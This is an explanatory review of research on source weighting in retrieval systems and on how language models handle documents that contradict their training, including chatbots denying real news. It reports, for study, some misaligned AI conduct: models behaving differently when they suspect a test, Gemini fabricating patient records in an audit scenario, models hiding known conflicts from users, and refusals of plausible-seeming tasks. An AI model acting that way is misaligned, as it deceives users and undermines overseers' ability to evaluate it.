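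1. A language model answers each question from one source's documents at a time. A second program replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights.
3. Each source's reliability *w* is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
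4. The source's weight becomes *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The system then repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has found relevant answers in four of them. It then combines those answers by weighted vote.

These weights favour strong sources less than log-odds weights do. With nine sources, one with a reliability of 0.95 gets a weight of 7.55 and one with a reliability of 0.6 gets 4.4, so two weak sources can outvote a strong one. The risk is reduced when a question has many possible wrong answers, because two independent sources then seldom make the same mistake. The limit of four sources is a bigger obstacle for local sites, because the system never consults their reports if four higher-rated but outdated sources mention the drug.

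Hwang and colleagues tested the system on nine simulated sources. Honest sources gave true information 90% of the time and hostile ones 10% of the time. These are the shares of correct answers with the model Llama 3 on Natural Questions:

| Method | 1 hostile source | 4 hostile sources | 7 hostile sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
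| Equal votes | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities when seven of the nine sources were hostile, and far better than one that gave every source an equal vote. This is the best evidence for source weighting, but it depends on how the researchers made the false documents. They drew each hostile source's answer at random from nine wrong ones, so only the honest sources tended to agree. If all seven hostile sources had given the same wrong answer, they would usually have won the first vote and then received the highest reliability scores. Outdated sources also tend to share one wrong answer.

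The researchers also scored three real sources, using Google News for comparison: two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. Of the account's 244 posts from early January 2025, 73.8% were true, but the system estimated 66.0%. It misjudged about 20% of the posts, compared with 5% and 7% of the politicians' claims. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of other sources on recent events. The low estimate is weak evidence on its own, since the system underrated one of the politicians by almost as much.

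They acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for the same reason, because few other sources cover them. The scores also need regular updates, and a source with a good score can suddenly publish a lot of false information, for example after somebody hacks its account.

### How being first can lower a score

Scoring sources by how often they agree with the majority can lower a source's score for being right before the others. Suppose a local site answers 100 test questions correctly, but on 20 of them most sources still give the old answer because they haven't reported the news yet. The site scores 80%. Another site repeats what most sources say and scores 99%. With log-odds weights, the first site gets 1.39 and the second 4.60, so it takes four sites like the first to outvote one like the second.

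*Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies a model in which judges estimate experts' competence from how often they expect to agree with them. If a judge is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an expert about 95%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). The judge therefore estimates the expert's accuracy at 68%, slightly below the judge's own actual accuracy. On facts that have just changed, an outdated judge might be right only 30% of the time. The two would then agree on 32% of questions, giving the expert a log-odds weight of about −0.75, and the judge would treat the expert's accurate reports as evidence that those reports are false. The same problem occurs in expectation-based updating, described earlier, except that here the expectation comes from other sources.

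The system can restore the lost marks if it keeps dated copies of each source's claims and scores them again once the other sources have caught up. The 20 early reports then count as correct. If it scores only current pages, the site gets the same marks as the sites that copied it later. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a method that uses sources' update histories to track both copying and changes in the true values. But many methods use a single snapshot, and *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2015) leaves conflicts caused by outdated values to future research.

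### New and local sources

A new source has no record, so it gets a default weight. The default was 0.8 in Google's program, but Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon rated unknown sources below users' posts. They also tried adjusting the weights after each question, but a type of source that never reached the top five kept its starting weight. A low default can last indefinitely, because the system never retrieves the documents that could show it was too low.

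Even established sites may provide few facts to judge them by. In Google's data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts. The program could pool these pages with others from the same website, but that doesn't help a new site with only a few pages.

Some caution about new sources is justified. A common way to estimate reliability from a short record is (correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 2). A source with no record gets 0.5, one with three correct claims out of three gets 0.8, and it takes 18 out of 18 to reach 0.95. If sources are weighted by the log-odds of these estimates, a source at 0.5 has zero weight, so an attacker gains nothing by setting up a thousand new sites, whereas a system that counts pages would accept the false claim. When a system can't check a claim itself, the publisher's record is often the best evidence it has. But log-odds weighting also gives zero weight to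 a new site that is the first to report something true.

Local sources have a different problem, which is a lack of other sources to confirm them. A small-town paper may be the only one to cover the town council, so it can be right for years without confirmation. Sources in less common languages also have fewer others to agree with them, and systems may not consult them much. Stanford researchers found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet, as a later section describes.

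### What language models treat as credible

Language models also weigh sources when nobody gives them scores. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model pictures of news articles, changing only the name of the newspaper, and asked whether it was a credible news source. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" ranged from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The order of the eight outlets largely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though the model overrated the *Daily Mail*. A trusted name also outweighed warning signs in the article. The question was about the source, so the name should have mattered a lot, and Liao and Cao consider most of the preference justified.

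A source's name also affects models' answers when the question is about the article itself. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose among three real reports of the same event. Swapping the outlets' names changed which reports the models picked, and telling them not to favour any outlet made little difference. Some of the preferences were sensible. When choosing between research papers, the models picked one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% if it was computer vision.

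Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models with invented sources and facts so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation, though most slightly favoured a local paper on local matters.

But repetition reversed these preferences. When the prompt contained the same social media user's claim twice, all 13 models preferred it to a government agency's. On average, the repetition shifted the probability of the answer by 30 percentage points. When two different users made the claim but it appeared only once, the shift was 6 points. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources, so a developer who leaves the weighting to the model loses much of the protection against copies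 that are easy to make. The tests were in English and didn't let the models reason before answering.

Newer models have strong source preferences too. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs where one item met one fewer of the user's requirements and the model picked only one of the two. Models picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Missing information strengthened the preference. If a listing had no price, models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap, and adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference. First reports of news usually lack details as well, so a model may fill the gaps with assumptions about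 the source, although Song and colleagues didn't test news.

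## When a document contradicts what the model learned

Filters and source scores determine which documents reach a language model. A document that gets through may still contradict what the model learned in training. The model can then adopt the document's claim, keep its old answer, decline to answer, or tell the user about the conflict.

### The basic experiment

Researchers test how a model handles this conflict by asking it the same question twice, first without a document and then with one that states a different answer from the model's first. The first answer comes from what the model learned in training. They record whether the second answer matches the document, the first answer or neither. Replacing a correct answer with a false one from the document is a false acceptance, and keeping a wrong answer when the document is true is a false rejection.

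Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both errors with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. For each question, they took a passage containing the right answer and made copies with wrong answers. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with others that ranged from similar to comical (Bob Green could become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface). They tested six models prominent in early 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

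In one example, the true passage gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage and 30 mg with it. It also answered 45 mg when an altered copy gave that figure, but it still answered 20 mg when other copies gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

When only the earlier answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 63% of the time. The paper's abstract says that models did this over 60% of the time, but that is true only of these two. The other four ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 53% for Llama 3. When only the document was right, the six models adopted its answer 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own wrong answer just 4% to 7% of the time. (The paper also prints a set of rates half as large, apparently because they are shares of both kinds of case together.)

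With one document and an ordinary prompt, these models were much more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. But many of the wrong answers they gave without a document were probably guesses, which are easy to give up. On the news questions, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time without a document and gave its answers an average probability of 47%. With the true article, it was right 97% of the time. Facts that changed after training are a harder case, because the model may give the outdated answer a high probability.

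### Distance and confidence

The further a document's claim was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. Wu and colleagues describe this as distance from the model's own earlier answer, but their charts measure distance from the correct answer. The two are the same when the model's earlier answer was correct. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability a model gave its earlier answer, it was also 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject.

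Both patterns roughly follow Bayes' rule. But if an agency did cut the maximum dose of a drug to a tenth of its previous level, the true notice would look exactly like one with a misplaced decimal point.

To reduce false acceptance, Wu and colleagues compared how confident the model was in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual level, and kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. For GPT-4o, this correction reduced false acceptance from about 61% to 21% but raised false rejection from about 4% to 17%. In conflicts where either the document or the model is right, it reduces the total number of these errors only if the document is false in more than about a quarter of cases. If the document is false in half of 1,000 such conflicts, GPT-4o makes about 325 errors without the correction and 192 with it. If the document is false in only a tenth of them,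 it makes about 99 errors without the correction and 174 with it.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) separated how plausible a contradiction is from what the task requires. They first identified beliefs that a model stated consistently across several phrasings of a question. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one that did. For example, if a model believes that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

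Sun and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer only from its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model also did not fully follow the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. The conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

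The plausible passages came from collections in which a question has more than one documented answer, so they were not necessarily false. The experiment therefore shows what makes a model depart from what it learned, but not whether doing so makes it more accurate. A true report that sounded as odd as the dance party would presumably have had little effect.

Researchers often use a second model to grade such experiments, and that model's beliefs can also distort the results. In one case, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The tested model agreed but repeated dangerous advice from its document, such as applying motor oil. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the answer wrong because of this advice, although it was instructed only to compare the answer with the reference. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less closely than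 the human graders agreed with each other.

### Why models look stubborn in some studies and gullible in others

Early experiments suggested that models tend to keep the answers they learned. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that one passage said the United States fought Taiwan, not Germany, in the First World War. But *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily gave up their answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second.

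Much of the gap comes from the quality of the documents. When a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still points to the original answer. Xie and colleagues cite a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a swap that made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. A model that ignores such a passage is arguably reading it properly. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a complete, fluent passage supporting the wrong answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, confirmed the effect in 31 models, all of which followed a false claim more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported it than when it stood alone in one sentence. The median increase was 19 points.

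A model's answer also depends on how many passages it is given and whether they agree. When Xie and colleagues gave models one passage that supported what they had learned and another that contradicted it, the models mostly kept their learned answer. In ClashEval, adding four related pages reduced GPT-4o's adoption of false answers from 58% to 38%, but its adoption of true ones only from 90% to 87%. But many passages can override what a model learned if they all agree. When *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* altered every retrieved passage, models gave the original answer only 2% to 15% of the time.

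*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern in notes that several AI agents share. When the notes were the only source and contained one false claim, models repeated it in 97% to 99% of tests. When the notes also contained a true claim, models gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false claims and one true claim, they gave only the false answer in 42% of tests. These results suggest that models could reject the first report of a drug's withdrawal, because it usually arrives among older pages that agree with the model's memory.

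Whether a model follows a document can depend more on its instructions than on anything else. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentence with two different instructions. When told to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it between 6% of the time (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3). Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing a question, for instance by starting with "Of course", changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 80 points according to their abstract, or 95 according to the main text.

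Models also resist a contradicting document more once they have given their own answer. In another of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false sentence 99% of the time when it came with the question, but only 85% of the time when the model had already answered earlier in the conversation. After answering, it followed the false sentence 95% of the time for obscure facts and 72% for famous ones. Resisting more on famous facts is sensible if those facts are settled. But a drug that doctors have prescribed for forty years is also well known, so a model may resist the news that the drug has been withdrawn.

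The same model can look stubborn or gullible depending on how well written the document is, what other material comes with it and what instructions the model is given. Calling a model either one therefore makes little sense without describing the test.

### Why false documents alone make a poor test

Many of these studies use only false documents. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, for example, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answers correctly by itself, added misinformation, and counted how often the model switched to the false answer, which is a reasonable way to measure false acceptance. They found that most models accepted misinformation more readily when it seemed to come from the user than when it seemed to come from the model's own side of the conversation. Three of the four open models showed this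 preference only after they were trained to follow instructions.

But a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on such a test, because the researchers keep only questions that the model already answers correctly. No document can improve an answer. If developers chose models or prompts by this score alone, they would select for false rejection without noticing it. Wu and colleagues gave this as a reason for including true documents in ClashEval.

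The opposite mistake is also possible. Some tests reward a model for repeating a document's claims even when they are false, so a model that accepted every claim would score highest.

### Measuring both errors on old and new events

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested both errors on 3,629 questions about dated events. About half concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested on them. The rest concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. For each question, a language model wrote three short news-style passages: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one without enough information to answer.

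Six models answered the questions, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was available only for the newer events. None is among the newest models; GPT-5.1, for instance, came out a year before the benchmark.

The main comparison was between two prompts. A plain prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two disagreed. A checking prompt told it to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either base its answer mainly on the passage or decline to answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer from a false passage and how often it answered correctly when given a true one.

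| Events and model | False answer adopted, plain prompt | False answer adopted, checking prompt | Correct with true passage, plain prompt | Correct with true passage, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Older: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| Older: GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Older: GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
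| Older: o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| Newer: DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Newer: Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| Newer: GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Newer: GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| Newer: o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Newer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

On questions about older events, the checking prompt made every model more likely to adopt a false answer from a false passage and to miss the correct answer when given a true one. With false passages, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 599 questions where it had not done so under the plain prompt, including 552 it had answered correctly. With true passages, it missed 550 questions it had previously answered correctly, and on 536 of these it declined to answer. o4-mini made both errors on a question about which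 caucus two members of Congress tried to form in 2021. It adopted the invented "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage but declined to answer when the true passage named the America First Caucus.

Without a passage, the models could answer only 1% to 10% of the questions about newer events, so they had little to check a passage against. Under the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 gave the passage's answer 71.6% of the time, whether the passage was true or false. Its acceptance of a claim was therefore no evidence that the claim was true. The checking prompt reduced its false acceptances by 10.7 percentage points and its correct answers by 15.6. In the 247 cases where it stopped repeating a falsehood, it refused to answer 243 times and answered correctly only four times.

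The table also shows that checking made the gap between true and false passages worse on newer events in all six models. Five lost more correct answers than false ones, while o4-mini adopted more false answers and gave fewer correct ones. This may be because a language model wrote the false passages to sound plausible, whereas real events can seem implausible. Some true passages may also have stated the answer less clearly. Lai and Huang didn't test either explanation.

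To find which part of the checking prompt caused the trouble, they told five models to give the passage priority but not to check it, using 902 of the newer questions. All five adopted more false answers than under the plain prompt, and o4-mini's rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%. With the checking prompt, every model's rate was lower than with the priority instruction alone, but o4-mini's fell only to 95.6%, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 96.7% to 79.2%. So checking seems to help somewhat, but telling the model to give the passage priority can do more harm than the check prevents. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison can't separate the two effects exactly.

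When the passage lacked an answer, Claude 3.7 declined to answer 81% of the newer questions under the plain prompt, while GPT-4.1 Mini declined only 27%. Declining is useful in these cases, but Claude's high rate probably has the same cause as its failures to use true passages.

The model that wrote the passages also graded the answers, and no people checked the grades. A second model gave the same grade to 92% of a sample of 200 answers. The passages had no named source or publication date, and each question came with only one passage, so the results don't show how models would treat a report from a regulator's website.

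### What a warning changes

Lai and Huang also tried telling the models in the prompt that the passage might be deliberately misleading, that their own knowledge took precedence, and that a passage contradicting that knowledge was probably wrong.

On older events, all five models adopted fewer false answers with the warning than under the plain prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. GPT-5.1's rate of false acceptance fell from 42.7% to about 22%. The warning also restored the correct answer on 546 of the 552 questions where the checking prompt had replaced it with a false one.

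For newer events, Lai and Huang tested the warning only on o4-mini. It reduced false acceptance from 82.3% to 75.2% but also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. In another prompt, they told the model to settle on its own answer before comparing it with the passage. False acceptance was then 84.1%, no better than with the plain prompt.

The warning cost almost nothing on older events because the true passages mostly agreed with what the models had learned. On most of the newer events, the models had no answer of their own to defend. Neither result tells us what happens when a model confidently remembers a fact that has since changed. In that case the prompt instructs it to reject the true passage. (The next section covers chatbots that deny real events.)

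Warnings don't work on every model. When Han and colleagues added a simple warning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini accepted less misinformation, but four smaller open models showed no significant change. Developers can also train models to handle conflicts better, which a later section covers.

### Whether models tell the user about the conflict

If a model silently chooses between a document and what it learned in training, the user has no reason to check the answer. A wrong choice does less damage if the model mentions the conflict.

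*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used advanced questions in health, economics and psychology that all five models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could reliably answer. A language model then wrote a convincing document in support of a wrong answer. The models took a multiple-choice test, which also included questions from two older benchmarks, and had to justify their answers in a few sentences.

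Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often noted the conflict in their reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer) but left it out of the justification. Chat programs often hide this reasoning, so the user may never learn of the conflict. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, mentioned the conflict to the user more often than in its reasoning. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the correct answer.

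Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests. In one, the user wanted help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds, based on a document that recommended draining the space around the lung when the patient needed fluid removed from around the heart. GPT-5.4 usually complied, and it corrected the error more often than any other model. Sonnet 5 refused more often, and when it complied it was less likely to point out the problem. Higher stakes did not make the models consistently more likely to mention a conflict.

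Plausibility had a much larger effect. The models mentioned the conflict almost every time when the document's claim seemed impossible, but only about a quarter of the time when it seemed most plausible. They were therefore least likely to warn users about the errors that users would find hardest to spot. If the same pattern holds for true reports, one that sounds implausible would probably get a warning. A warning does little harm if the model still passes the report on. But Sonnet 5 also refused more tasks as documents became less plausible, and a refusal could keep a surprising truth from the user.

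## Why language models dismiss real recent events

Chatbots in everyday use have also rejected true information, sometimes telling users that a widely reported event never happened. The best-documented cases date from November 2025 to February 2026.

### Gemini and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Gemini would not accept that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it dismissed news articles, images and real Wikipedia entries as fakes. It pointed to small details in image search results as signs that the images were AI-generated, and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini looked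 up the news and accepted the date.

Karpathy had supplied everything Gemini saw before that, so Gemini was right not to count the articles as independent reports. But its prior was wrong, because users are far more likely to be right about the year than to forge encyclopedia entries.

Karpathy suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. But Gemini also misjudged the date when its system prompt was correct. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent AI developments, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue, using a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini treated that date as being in the future, the newsletter as fiction and OpenAI's GPT-5 as an invented model. Its reply contained the edits but mentioned none of this, so Blair found out only by reading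 a summary of the reasoning.

Search didn't always remove the doubt either. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the dates on the search results as a warning sign and their references to a second Trump term as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it decided that true search results were probably simulated, and took the date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. The user found that Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. In such cases the model passes on true information that it has classified as false in its reasoning, which does little harm as long as the disbelief doesn't affect the answer.

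### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity, a search chatbot, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

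When Marcus tried ChatGPT again a couple of hours later, it no longer denied the event, and he concluded that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem by hand. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test on 5 January in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. The magazine attributes the earlier denial to ChatGPT not having searched. That seems more likely because it doesn't require a secret fix, although a single successful search two days later can't rule one out.

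In a separate test, ChatGPT found news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented the reports as speculative, according to Republic World (2026). Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. Calling early reports of a military raid unconfirmed is a much milder error than denying the raid, and in the first hour it might not be an error.

### When a chatbot doesn't search

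Most chatbots don't search the web for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. As Columbia Journalism Review explains, an automated router uses a question's wording and context to decide whether the model needs to search. If the router wrongly skips the search, the model answers from its training data alone. For the version of ChatGPT that *WIRED* used, those data ended in September 2024.

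Perplexity's failure had another cause. A company spokesperson told *WIRED* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent fewer computing resources on it, which could lead to an answer based on old data. The spokesperson didn't explain what had triggered the flag. If the claim was flagged because it was surprising, then the filter mistook a true claim for fraud and kept the model from getting the evidence that would have corrected its answer.

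*WIRED* described answers that dismiss real recent events as expected behaviour for systems whose training data end at a certain date. *Columbia Journalism Review* objects that companies advertise live search as the fix for old training data, so failing to search on a plain question about current events is a defect. The second argument is better because users can't see how the router works or know which questions it will get wrong.

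*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots depend on search. The chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about the day's news in the US and Canada. With search, their accuracy ranged from 89% to 97%. Without it, accuracy ranged from 51% to 61%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Grok 4 depended on search the most. Its errors rose from fewer than one a day with search to about 12 without it, out of 25 questions.

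A lack of search explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but not why the model denies it instead of saying that it can't tell whether the event happened.

### The two senses of the current year

One possible reason language models dismiss real recent events is that they assume the wrong current date. A developer can put the date in the prompt, as Google did with Gemini, but this may fix only part of the problem.

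*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* distinguishes two ways a model can represent the present. The *declarative* year is the one it gives when asked, for example when a prompt asks for a story that begins with the current year. The *associative* year is implied by the verb tenses it predicts. A model completing "In 1960 there" will probably choose "was", while for a future year "is", "are" or "will" is more likely. The associative year is the first year for which these present and future verbs are more probable than "was" and "were".

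Models learn the associative year and the stated year at different stages. In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. It also shifts when the data changes. Two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, had associative years of 2021 and 2022 after the first stage of training, and 2023 and 2024 after a second stage on a different collection of text. Their stated years were still inconsistent after the second stage, and mostly years too early. Both versions reliably stated 2023 only after further training on examples of instructions and answers.

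The researchers then tried to change both the stated year and the associative year. When a system prompt named a different year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of tests, but their associative year matched it in only 1.7%. Further training on examples with altered dates moved the associative year to the target in one of eight models. Directly editing a model's parameters could change either year, but changing one did not change the other.

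A model can correctly state that it is 2026 and still use the future tense when writing about 2026. This resembles Gemini's reasoning, which included the date from the prompt but treated it as part of a hypothetical. The resemblance isn't proof, because these experiments used small open models and measured verb choice, not whether the models treated the news as true.

### Not having heard of an event

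How strongly a model's failure to recall an event counts as evidence against it depends on when the event is said to have happened. Suppose somebody tells a model with training data up to late 2024 that an army captured a foreign president in 2022. If the capture had happened, the training data would contain thousands of articles about it, and the model would fail to recall it perhaps once in 1,000 times. If it hadn't happened, the model would have nothing to recall. Recalling nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the story is false.

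Now suppose the story dates the capture to 2026. The model would recall nothing about it whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A model that treats this story like the 2022 one makes the odds a thousand times too low, so a report that deserved even odds would end up with a probability of about 0.1%. This error would lead to answers like "That didn't happen," though ChatGPT's actual reasons are unknown.

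The right response without search is to abstain, and many models have learned to do so. *LLMLagBench* asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, without search, and told them to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. For events after the last boundary the test found in each model's knowledge, these were the shares of questions that models declined to answer:

| Model | Declined |
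|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% |
| Grok 4 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% |

These figures measure how often models declined to answer, not how often they denied that an event had happened. A rate of 99% is good here. Gemma 3 4B mostly guessed instead, and its average score for those later events was 0.14 out of 2. But models can also decline too often. *LLMLagBench* warns that developers may have trained a model to refuse questions about events after a declared date even if its training data contain later material. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, a period it partly knew.

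Whether a model abstains or denies an event may depend on how the user asks. A model can answer "Who won the election?" with "I don't know", but "Why did the United States capture Maduro?" contains a claim, and developers want models to correct false claims in users' questions. If a model can't tell an event it has never heard of from one that never happened, training it to correct false claims could also teach it to correct users who are right. This would be worse in a model that is reluctant to abstain. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer a question correctly in one benchmark of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

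A model can also miss a change without denying anything. In another *LLMLagBench* test, researchers indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model applied an older, less protective American standard and expressed no doubt that it was current. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, about four months after the model's knowledge appears to end. Nobody had mentioned the new limit, so the model had no claim to reject, and the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

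### Suspicion of being tested

In its reasoning, Gemini also often explained news it didn't recognise as part of a test. Blair reports that it often put the probability of being in a simulated environment above 99%, and that it sometimes searched the web to check and became more convinced. Even during a casual coding task that needed no search, it estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated.

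Other companies' models also suspect tests. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of this suspicion rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The suspicion is often correct, because developers test models on many invented scenarios. Blair guesses that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere.

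Real news can strengthen a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to being in a test, and half of all tests contain startling news. If it expects startling news in only one of every 100 real searches, finding some raises that probability to about 85%. But a model whose training data ended more than a year ago should expect startling news often. If it expected such news in 90% of real searches, the same discovery would lower the probability to about 6%. A model that doesn't account for how out of date it is will therefore also tend to overestimate how often it is being tested.

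Training against *prompt injection* may also contribute. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it, sometimes by describing a bizarre situation that seems to call for drastic action. A model trained to distrust such text might also distrust honest pages about bizarre events. This is only a conjecture, and the other explanations fit the Gemini cases equally well.

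Whether a model takes a text for fiction hardly matters when it is editing a newsletter, but it could matter a lot more when the model can act. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* tested Gemini on tasks in which it could succeed by behaving unethically. In one, a clinic had to pass an audit that required complete patient records, but some of the data were missing, so the model could either make them up or let the clinic fail. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and classified the kind of situation the reasoning described.

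Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often than usual when it described a puzzle to solve or a simulation without real consequences. Hobbhahn reports that, in other experiments, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of a test and decreased when they added it. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of test the model thinks it is in. Google DeepMind's researchers warn that they did not show that Gemini's beliefs caused its behaviour, only that the two were associated.

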